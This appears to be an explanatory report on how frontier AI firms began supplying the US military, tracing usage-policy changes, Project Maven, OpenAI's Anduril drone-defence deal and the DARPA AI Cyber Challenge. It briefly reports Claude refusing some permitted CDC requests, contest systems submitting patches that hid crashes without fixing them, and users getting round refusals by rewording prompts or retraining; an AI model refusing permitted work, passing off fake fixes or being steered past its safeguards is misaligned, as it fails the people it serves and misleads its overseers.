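# How Frontier AI Companies First Worked with the US Military and How Their Stated Uses Widened

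## How AI models reach the military, and what companies first said about it

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026. At the start of 2024, most of them banned or restricted military use of their models. On 1 May 2026, the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven technology firms, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" covers both names.) Between those dates, the companies mostly described their military work in modest terms, such as cybersecurity, health care for veterans or the analysis of intelligence reports.

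### One model, many tasks

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large collections of text until it can answer almost any request with fitting text. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, defines the term similarly and adds that a model with access to software tools can carry out tasks without continuing direction from its user. Earlier military AI was narrower. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts language models with computer-vision systems, which developers often train on specialised images for one job, such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures.

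Users tell a language model what to do by typing a request, so the same model can do many military jobs without being rebuilt. A supply clerk can paste in a list of spare parts and ask for a completed procurement form. An analyst can paste in the transcript of an intercepted call and ask for a three-line summary, and a planner can paste in notes on forty sites and ask which to strike first. These jobs differ in the data people connect to the model and in what they do with its answers. Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false, and the kind of error that wastes a morning in a procurement form could kill someone in a ranking of sites to strike.

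Much of the military's early use of AI was office work. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, found that Pentagon agencies were mostly running small tests. Common uses included labelling and sorting data, and one AI executive conceded that most AI products were "not that useful yet". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites more than 200 AI use cases at the US Defense Logistics Agency and warns that treating them as ordinary productivity software narrows the public debate about how they shape military operations.

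### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Much of the companies' caution at the start of 2024 came from an earlier dispute. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to its forces, and Google became an early partner. Google's role was to use computer vision to detect and identify objects in military drone footage, which would free human analysts for other tasks. Hays recounts that the company insisted its technology served only "non offensive purposes".

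Many Google employees disagreed. In April 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). A dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition. On 1 June, an executive reportedly told staff that Google would not renew its contract for the work when it expired in 2019.

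Six days later, Google published *AI at Google: our principles*. Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies meant mainly to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same post, it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

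The pledge was narrower than its reputation. If analysing drone video was non-offensive, as Google maintained, the new wording did not clearly exclude Project Maven, the project that had provoked it. The pledge also covered only AI that Google itself designed or deployed. In The Independent's *Google pledges to not work on weapons after Project Maven backlash*, Jake Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union called it a "good start" but pointed out that it did not stop others from using Google's AI and computing infrastructure. Google withdrew its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

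### The Maven Smart System

Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, replaced Google. The main product of its work is the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources on one shared map and supports targeting. Strictly, "Maven" alone refers to the wider Pentagon programme, which includes other AI projects.

According to CSIS, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models scan satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator picks one, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's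 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Because this compares exercises with a war, it is better evidence of saved labour than of accuracy.

The Maven Smart System has spread fast. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The next month, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

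Language models were a late addition, which Palantir connects through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, a software layer that lets analysts question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections or ask for possible courses of action. CSIS reports an anonymous official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but the basis of the figure is unclear. These features ran on Anthropic's Claude, at least until the company broke with the Pentagon in early 2026. By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying "It's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

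How close did that put Claude to the choice of targets? Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the process, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike.
3. A specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
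5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to the units that will fly.

Maven speeds up some of these steps, while Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target. According to Defense One, Claude was an add-on that helped operators use Maven's other modules and did not itself recommend targets. Maven could already fuse data and assess bomb damage before language models existed. This account counters headlines about a chatbot choosing whom to bomb, but an assistant that summarises detections and drafts courses of action still affects which options a commander looks at.

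### Four routes from company to military

A commercial model can reach a soldier or an analyst in four ways, one of which is through Palantir's software. These routes differ in who writes the rules and who can see what happens afterwards.

Under a **direct contract**, the AI company negotiates terms with the Pentagon and can include its own limits if the Pentagon accepts them. Since late 2025, the Pentagon has pressed hard for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* explains that this clause prevents a company from imposing its own moral or technical restrictions. A company can still keep some control over matters other than permitted uses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February 2026 that the company would decide which models to deploy and how their safeguards worked, and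 would keep the models in the cloud and off "edge systems", which can include aircraft and drones. A company that hosts the model itself can usually log requests, but it may see nothing of the model's use on a classified network.

A **cloud provider** such as Microsoft or Amazon rents out computing power and offers other companies' models alongside it. Microsoft announced in 2024 that Pentagon agencies could use OpenAI's models through its Azure service for less sensitive information. The customer deals with the cloud provider, which has its own rules. Klyman (2024) compares the rules of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, and notes that providers' policies do not fully match developers' policies and that private contracts between the two may alter the terms in ways outsiders cannot check. Amazon's cloud business carried models from seven developers, and Anthropic's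 rules agreed with those of each of the others on fewer than 60 per cent of the categories Klyman counted. Amazon would have had to enforce several different sets of rules to honour them all, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers tried. The provider is also better placed than the developer to see how customers use the models.

A **defence contractor** builds the model into a product and sells that to the government. Palantir did this with Claude, and Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, has worked with OpenAI on defence against drones. The contractor accepts the AI company's terms and the military signs with the contractor, so the AI company's rules apply to the military only indirectly. Public contract records name the main contractor, so the AI company may not appear in them. Routes can also be combined. In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer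 AI services centred on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune (2024).

The last route needs no agreement with anyone. Meta and some other developers publish their models' **weights**, the numerical parameters that training produces, and anybody can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer sets rules in a licence but has few ways to monitor how the model is used, and cannot withdraw a copy once it is on a military server. Klyman points out that lawyers do not know whether copyright covers model weights, and if it does not, the licence would be hard to enforce.

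### What a usage policy can enforce

On every route, the company controls how its model is used mainly through its usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do with the model. Developers make these rules binding by including them in terms of service or licences. If a customer breaks the rules, the company can warn the customer, limit the number of requests or close the account, but only if somebody notices the violation.

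Companies can help enforce the rules by training the model to refuse certain requests or by adding filters that block them. These measures do not always match the policy. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Users can also get around refusals with carefully worded prompts or by training the model further.

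Klyman thinks usage policies still have some force over corporate customers, who worry about lawsuits, and the same should be true of defence contractors. When the military itself uses a model on a network the supplier can't monitor, the supplier has to rely on the military's promise to follow the policy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". A company can also rewrite its policy at any time, or agree to softer terms in a private contract.

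### Where the companies stood at the start of 2024

OpenAI had the plainest rule, a ban on "military and warfare" uses, which it deleted on 10 January 2024. The ban's practical effect is unclear. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban. It also reported signs that military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

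Meta's rule was just as broad. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covered its downloadable model, prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US arms-export rules. But developers have the least power to enforce their rules when they distribute a model by download.

Anthropic had no general ban on military customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September, forbade customers to design or use weapons, break into computer systems, or track people covertly, and it listed "battlefield management applications" under covert tracking. Read literally, that phrase seems to conflict with the Maven Smart System, since Palantir's documentation lists "battlespace management" among the system's basic capabilities. Anthropic replaced the policy in June 2024, five months before Palantir announced that it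 would bring Claude to classified networks.

Google still had its 2018 pledge, but its separate rules for customers of its generative AI were looser on weapons. Klyman found that seven developers' policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content in the spring of 2024. Google's did not. xAI, the newest of the five companies, released its Grok-1 model for download that spring without an acceptable use policy.

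The companies therefore started from different positions. OpenAI and Meta had ruled out military work entirely, so they would have to change their rules to do any. Google could do much of this work without breaking its existing commitments.

### Stated purpose, permitted use and documented use

Arguments about these companies often confuse three things. A *stated purpose* is the reason a company publicly gave for its military work when that work began. *Permitted use* is what the company's policy or contract allowed on a given date, whether or not anyone did it. *Documented use* is what people did with the model, as shown by a court record, an official statement or a sourced news report.

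When Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024, they said Claude would help analyse data and review documents. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using Anthropic's technology in the war on Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. The policy doesn't show that anyone used Claude for offensive cyber operations, and the Fortune report doesn't show that Anthropic had war planning in mind in 2024.

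### Four measures of widening

"Widening" can mean several things as well, and a company may move on one measure while staying put on another.

- **Tasks allowed.** In 2023 Anthropic's general policy prohibited breaking into computer systems; by 2026 its policy for Pentagon suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations.
- **Customers.** A company may start with a single research agency and end up serving most of the Pentagon's staff through GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI on unclassified systems.
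- **Network.** Models usually begin on unclassified systems, move to systems for sensitive but unclassified information, and then to secret and top secret networks, where the supplier may lose sight of them.
- **Closeness to the use of force.** Scheduling aircraft repairs is a long way from a strike. Building a target database is nearer, matching targets with munitions nearer still, and a weapon that selects and fires on its own is at the far end.

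The last measure matters most to critics and is the hardest to apply. Some firms try to stay out of the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps of an attack, but a former Pentagon official told Hays that this reluctance sometimes fades as the sums grow: "Once you get in, you want to expand." Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that it is "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while disclaiming any part in weapons, because a weapon depends on the command system around it. Her argument seems right for targeting software but much less persuasive for procurement forms.

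## OpenAI ends its ban on military use, January 2024

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024. In the changelog, it described the new version only as clearer and more specific about particular services. The Intercept compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare".

### The wording before and after

The old policy, in force since February 2023, was mainly a list of things customers could not do. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), the list included generating malware, violating people's privacy, high-risk government decision-making and any activity with a "high risk of physical harm", such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare".

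The new policy let customers use OpenAI's services "as you see fit" as long as they obeyed the law and did not harm themselves or others, according to *OpenAI*, a news story in The Independent. OpenAI named some kinds of harm explicitly: developing or using weapons, injuring others, destroying property, and breaching the security of a service or system without authorisation.

The rule on weapons became slightly stricter because its example now covered using weapons as well as developing them. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" without replacing it. It also changed the general clause on physical harm, which attracted less notice. The clause had banned activity with a high *risk* of harm, and now it banned using the service *to* harm someone. An analyst who asks for a summary of an intercepted call is not using the model to harm anyone, even if an error in the summary later contributes to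 a missile strike on the wrong house.

The effect of the deletion depends on how broadly one reads the old ban. On a broad reading, "military" covered anything an armed force did, including payroll. If the mention of the military was only an example of physically dangerous activity, the ban didn't cover payroll. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, favoured the broad reading and called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". The table applies the old and new texts to some typical tasks.

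| Task for a military customer | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, budgeting, routine coding | Prohibited on the broad reading | Allowed |
| Scheduling repairs, moving supplies | Prohibited on the broad reading | Allowed |
| Finding and fixing flaws in civilian software | Unclear, according to OpenAI | Allowed |
| Summarising intelligence reports | Prohibited on the broad reading | Allowed, but not surveillance of communications |
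| Planning a mission | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Choosing or ranking targets | Prohibited | Unclear, probably prohibited |
| Breaking into an enemy's computers | Prohibited | Prohibited if "unauthorized" |
| Designing or operating a weapon | Prohibited | Prohibited |

It is unclear whether the new guidelines allow mission planning, because a plan for a raid is neither a weapon nor, by itself, an injury. Army Technology reported that Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, thought the guidelines could leave room for developing military strategy as well as budgeting tools. The rule on hacking also has a gap, since a government that orders a cyber operation will presumably regard it as authorised.

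When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say. Felix did confirm that the policy prohibited the listed harms by anyone, "including by the military".

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Felix's first explanation was that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users around the world could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix said "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp.

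Felix gave another reason in a later email. OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The company told Engadget (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*) that this work was already under way and aimed to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It had not been clear whether the old ban on military use allowed such projects, so the new text would provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

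Readability is a poor explanation for removing the ban, because "military and warfare" was one of the plainest phrases in the policy, and deleting it made the rules for a military customer harder to work out. The DARPA project is a better explanation, but OpenAI had joined it five months before lifting the ban. DARPA (2023) named OpenAI as a collaborator in August 2023, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. That the ban hadn't stopped OpenAI from joining fits the company's claim that the old wording was confusing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the whole prohibition when an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have been enough.

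Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that Makanju confirmed the DARPA work in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. Makanju also said that OpenAI had held initial talks with the US government about helping to prevent suicide among veterans. She said many people had thought the old ban ruled out such uses, which were "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". OpenAI kept its bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people.

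### What came of the DARPA project

DARPA's project was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. It focused on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, that run in hospitals, banks and public utilities. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a federal health research agency.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, including the network tools curl and Wireshark, and left each team's system to work alone for about 143 hours. A system could score points by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which proved the flaw existed. It could earn more points with a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

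DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), using the full competition database in *SoK*, counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Many of that study's authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

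OpenAI's contribution was modest. It gave each finalist $50,000 in credits for its models, $350,000 in all, along with technical support and a further $5,000 per team for the semifinal. Anthropic and Google gave the same. The credits were useful, since Zhang and colleagues found that about 94 per cent of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. But Bloomberg overstated OpenAI's role when it described the company as developing tools with the Defense Department, because universities and security firms developed the tools and OpenAI supplied some of the models.

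The systems performed well but were not ready for everyday use. Even among the two top-scoring teams, between 16 and 21 per cent of patches were wrong, for example because they hid the crash without fixing its cause. The systems ran on large rented computing clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which Zhang and colleagues saw as a barrier for individual developers and small teams. DARPA added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that brought the technology into real infrastructure software, and all seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source.

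The documented use matched OpenAI's stated cybersecurity purpose. It was defensive, most of it is open to inspection, and the people using OpenAI's models were contestants rather than soldiers. That also makes the project weak evidence that OpenAI needed to open its models to the armed forces. A Georgia Tech researcher looking for bugs in curl does not obviously count as "military and warfare" use, even if a Pentagon agency is paying for the prizes.

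### What came of the veteran-suicide talks

The other purpose, suicide prevention, is much less documented. Makanju had spoken only of initial talks, but later accounts made the work sound further along. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the US military, wrote the next day that OpenAI had "teamed up with the Defense Department" to explore the idea. In October, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) cited an earlier company statement that OpenAI's tools would be used for an "unspecified" suicide-prevention initiative.

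OpenAI's later accounts of its national security work don't mention any project resulting from the talks about veterans. These talks were the most sympathetic example it gave for lifting the ban, and the only one with no known result. Its October 2024 statement mentioned DARPA, the US Agency for International Development and Los Alamos National Laboratory, but neither that statement nor its 2026 principles for such partnerships mentioned veterans. A small pilot could have gone ahead without publicity, so these omissions don't prove that the talks came to nothing.

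### The route through Microsoft

The Pentagon could already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its models on the Azure cloud service. According to The Intercept, Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI lifted the ban.

The Pentagon seems to have used this access. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the department experimented with the Azure service in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year but did not say when the Pentagon got it. The spokesperson added that Microsoft's own terms applied. If OpenAI's usage policy never bound customers who used its models through Azure, the January 2024 change mattered less for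 the Pentagon's access to the models than for OpenAI's freedom to work with the Pentagon directly.

In May 2024 Microsoft went on to put GPT-4 into a top-secret cloud with no internet connection, though the government had not yet accredited the model for real work there. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told DefenseScoop (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024) that the Defense Department was "swimming in data" and needed help to sort it. His examples covered both intelligence work, such as geospatial information, and office work, such as proposals and personnel records.

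Microsoft (2025) dates the Pentagon's authorisation for sensitive but unclassified information to September 2024 and its authorisation for secret information to February 2025. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reported that the top-secret cloud was approved slightly earlier in 2025, which let intelligence and defence agencies use the newer GPT-4o on their most classified material. On the network measure of widening, OpenAI's technology had therefore reached the highest level about a year after the ban ended. These approvals show only what use was permitted, not which agencies used the models or what they used them for.

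On 30 September 2024, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of the continent, justified buying Microsoft's Azure services without considering other vendors. In a document that The Intercept obtained, the command listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential. It argued that without Microsoft's AI tools it would struggle to extract "actionable insights" from its data, and warned of delayed decisions and "compromised situational awareness". The purchase was worth less than $15 million, but that covers cloud computing in general, and OpenAI's share is unknown.

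The Intercept called this the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in the field. OpenAI replied that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. The reply was accurate, since the command had bought from Microsoft. Outsiders may therefore learn little about who uses a company's models from its list of its own partners. The document contains few details of how the command planned to use the tools, so readers can't tell from it whether they played any part in an airstrike.

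### OpenAI's own military business in 2024

OpenAI was also preparing to sell directly. It appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024, and hired former Pentagon officials to run its national security work. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon business.

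On 24 October 2024, the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI published its own position the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should lead in AI and that the technology could help them protect people and deter adversaries. Its product policy and national security teams would assess each proposed use against the usage policies and a set of values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These values are too general to decide many cases, but OpenAI also suggested specific uses, such as scientific research, logistics, translation, summarisation, and studying and reducing harm to civilians.

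These uses went well beyond the two purposes OpenAI had stated in January. Logistics and summarisation are ordinary military support work, which the old policy, read broadly, prohibited and the new one allowed. OpenAI still said it prohibited "anyone" from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

In November, FedScoop's *OpenAI further expands its generative AI work with the federal government* reported a limited partnership between OpenAI and the Air Force Research Laboratory, the first in the Defense Department to use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations. Staff would use it only on unclassified systems, to find internal resources, write basic code and learn about AI. The arrangement was much more modest than the one Africa Command described in its purchase document. OpenAI had negotiated the laboratory's terms itself, whereas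 Microsoft had sold to Africa Command. OpenAI moved closer to the use of force with its later partnership with Anduril on defence against drones.

### What the first critics argued

Three researchers criticised the new policy in The Intercept in January 2024, each for a different reason.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, objected to the policy's focus on weapons. She thought that banning weapons but dropping "military and warfare" let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. The wording let the company avoid the question of military contracting.

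Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought that OpenAI had swapped a safety standard for a legal one. Much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so a rule that stresses compliance with the law excludes little of it. Khlaaf had earlier co-written a paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, and she argued that the company understood the danger. Because language models are biased and make things up, she said, their use in warfare "can only lead to" imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. (Trail of Bits went on to take second place in the AI Cyber Challenge.)

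Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said OpenAI had removed the words at a time when AI systems were being used to target civilians in Gaza. She also said the remaining language was too vague to show how the company would enforce it.

OpenAI replied that its policy still forbade using its tools to harm people, develop weapons, surveil communications, injure others or destroy property. This was true, but Suchman had already accepted that the weapons ban remained. She was asking about activities that support the use of weapons, and later events bore out her reading. Within nine months, a combatant command listed OpenAI's tools among the features essential to its mission and operational needs, and the weapons ban had not prevented the purchase.

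Khlaaf's prediction is harder to assess. Nothing on record from 2024 connects an OpenAI model with a civilian death, and "can only lead to" is too strong when military users were mostly handling documents. Her worry applies better to Africa Command, whose officials praised the tools' accuracy in their purchase document. Khlaaf, who had by then moved to the AI Now Institute, called this praise "extremely alarming" because such systems "consistently fabricate outputs". Myers West's doubts about enforcement look stronger after the report that the Pentagon had tested the models in 2023, when OpenAI still explicitly banned military use.

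### How the wording has changed since

OpenAI revised its policies again in January 2025, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. A more important revision took effect on 29 October 2025, four months after the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The weapons ban in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) covered "development, procurement, or use" and named conventional weapons. The policies also banned automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

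The same revision put national security back on the list of prohibited uses, but customers could use the services for national security or intelligence with OpenAI's "review and approval". The 2023 policy had banned military use, and the January 2024 policy had stopped mentioning it, but now OpenAI would decide customer by customer.

In July 2026, OpenAI published its principles for deciding which government and national security uses to support. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) presents them as consistent with the red lines in the company's contract with the Pentagon earlier that year. Under the principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or official oversight. It does not exclude offensive military operations, because it thinks the line between offence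 and defence depends too much on context.

Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" either. Systems that automate large parts of targeting need closer scrutiny, and people must exercise judgment over the use of force, but they don't have to approve every action a system takes. It can be enough for them to decide in advance what type of target the system may engage, where and for how long. In January 2024, whether OpenAI allowed targeting was open to interpretation, but by July 2026 the company had said in writing that it might approve such uses.

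OpenAI also narrowed its stated ban on surveillance. In 2024, its spokesperson listed "communications surveillance" as forbidden, with no exception for foreigners or governments. The 2026 principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and acknowledge that states need to collect foreign intelligence within limits.

The current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still prohibits developing, buying or using weapons, and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. It also lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" case by case, sometimes under separate written terms, and gives national security as an example. In 2024, Felix said the weapons ban applied to the military as it did to everyone else. The 2026 page does not list the exempt partners or the rules OpenAI has waived for them, so the public cannot tell from it whether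 the weapons ban still applies to the Pentagon.

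## OpenAI and Anduril: defence against drones

On 4 December 2024, eleven months after dropping its ban on military use, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker co-founded by Palmer Luckey in 2017. Anduril builds drones and command software, and AFP's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024) lists the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom among its customers. The partnership's stated purpose was to protect American and allied forces from drones.

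### What the companies announced

OpenAI and Anduril said in a joint statement, reproduced in full in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, that they would improve counter-drone systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". They would explore how OpenAI's models could quickly combine time-sensitive data, reduce human operators' workload and improve their "situational awareness", or grasp of what is happening around them.

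Anduril's main contribution was its library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations, which the companies planned to use to train OpenAI's models. A general model learns mostly from public text and pictures, few of which show what a hostile drone looks like to a military sensor. The companies did not describe the library's contents.

Anduril also brought Lattice, its command-and-control software, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. According to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), the Pentagon was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East, and an Anduril spokesperson said OpenAI's tools would help users "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately".

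The companies kept the financial terms private. Defense One suggested the deal might be connected to a new $100 million contract under which Anduril would pull together battlefield data for the Pentagon. Anduril also had a $200 million counter-drone contract with the Marine Corps, according to Techyes' *Openai anduril partnership counterdrone systems* (2024). It is not known whether OpenAI was to work on either contract.

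The companies committed to very little by saying they would "explore", but they described the partnership as serving "national security missions" in general. Axios's *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* called drone defence the "initial focus". "Initial" was Axios's word, but the joint statement did not rule out a second focus.

### How a base stops a drone

A counter-drone engagement has six steps. The companies did not say which steps OpenAI's models would assist with, so the right-hand column shows where they would most likely fit.

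| Step | What happens | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar, radio receivers, cameras or microphones pick up an object | Little, because specialised software handles raw signals faster |
| Track | Software joins successive detections into a path with a speed and heading | Little |
| Identify | Operators work out whether the object is a bird, a friendly drone, a hobbyist's or an enemy's | Compare sensor readings with flight schedules and reports of past attacks |
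| Assess | Operators judge where it is going, what it may carry and how urgent it is | Summarise the evidence and rank several threats |
| Choose a response | Operators weigh jamming, an interceptor or gunfire against the danger to anyone nearby | Set out the options or recommend one |
| Defeat | The chosen system disables or destroys the drone, and sensors check the result | Draft a report, unless the software lets the model trigger the response |

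Detection is difficult because small drones fly low and can look like birds on radar. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, tested counter-drone sensors by flying small drones singly and in groups without telling the finalists which ones to expect. A language model would not help much with detection. The functions OpenAI and Anduril announced fit the middle of the table, where operators have too much information to process in the time available.

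### A worked example

Suppose a radar picks up a small object at night, four kilometres from a base and flying straight towards it at 20 metres per second. It will arrive in 200 seconds. The tracking software needs 15 seconds to work out its path, and a camera and a radio receiver need another 45 to produce anything useful. By then the drone is 2.8 kilometres away. If an interceptor needs 40 seconds to launch and reach it, the operator has at most 100 seconds to decide.

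The model could use those seconds in several ways. The most limited use would be to report that the object is a quadcopter, that no friendly flight is due, that the receiver has found no radio link and that the path leads to the fuel store, and to leave the operator to draw the conclusion.

It might instead label the drone "hostile". If the base's rules allow operators to fire on hostile drones, this advice becomes part of the decision to fire, because the label largely determines whether they are allowed to.

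A further version recommends an interceptor, because jamming will probably fail against a drone with no radio link, and shows a "confirm" button below the recommendation. A human still decides, but an operator with 100 seconds and no separate source of information can do little more than check that the recommendation sounds sensible. In the last version, the system launches the interceptor unless someone objects in time.

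The model's output might be almost identical in all four cases. The cases differ in how the surrounding software and the base's rules treat that output, which is mainly up to Anduril and the military. OpenAI could honestly describe its model as giving information to operators and still not know how many steps lay between that information and firing a weapon.

Large attacks create pressure to use the last version. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, described one to Pirate Wires in which hundreds of drones, too many for any human to fight off, descend at night on a base where people are asleep. In the example above, 200 drones on the same course would leave the operator one second for each, before counting the time an interceptor needs. If a person had to approve every shot, most of the drones would get through.

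Automation brings a different danger. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* raises the question of whether it is ethical to deploy a weapon that can stop a drone swarm almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. For the sake of argument, one of its sources put the chance of unpredictable behaviour at one in a million. If the system at a single base judged 1,000 objects a day, with that chance of a mistaken shot each time, it would fire one such shot about every three years on average.

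### Does drone defence fit a policy against harm?

OpenAI's usage policy banned weapons and destroying property. Read literally, these bans ruled out much of drone defence, because a drone is property and an interceptor that blows it up is a weapon.

OpenAI did not publish a clause-by-clause answer, but its statements suggest one. It told staff that the work was limited to defensive systems intended to save American lives, and Altman said the partnership would help ensure that OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel". Shooting down a drone injures nobody on board, while letting it through may kill people on the ground, so if the policy exists to prevent harm, helping to stop the drone serves its purpose.

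This argument is good for a single armed drone flying at a barracks, because few people would read a ban on destroying property as protecting the drone. The weapons clause is harder to get around because it had no exception for defensive weapons. OpenAI would have to argue either that defensive weapons don't count, which the policy didn't say, or that its model only gives information to the people who use them, which depends on how Anduril builds the product.

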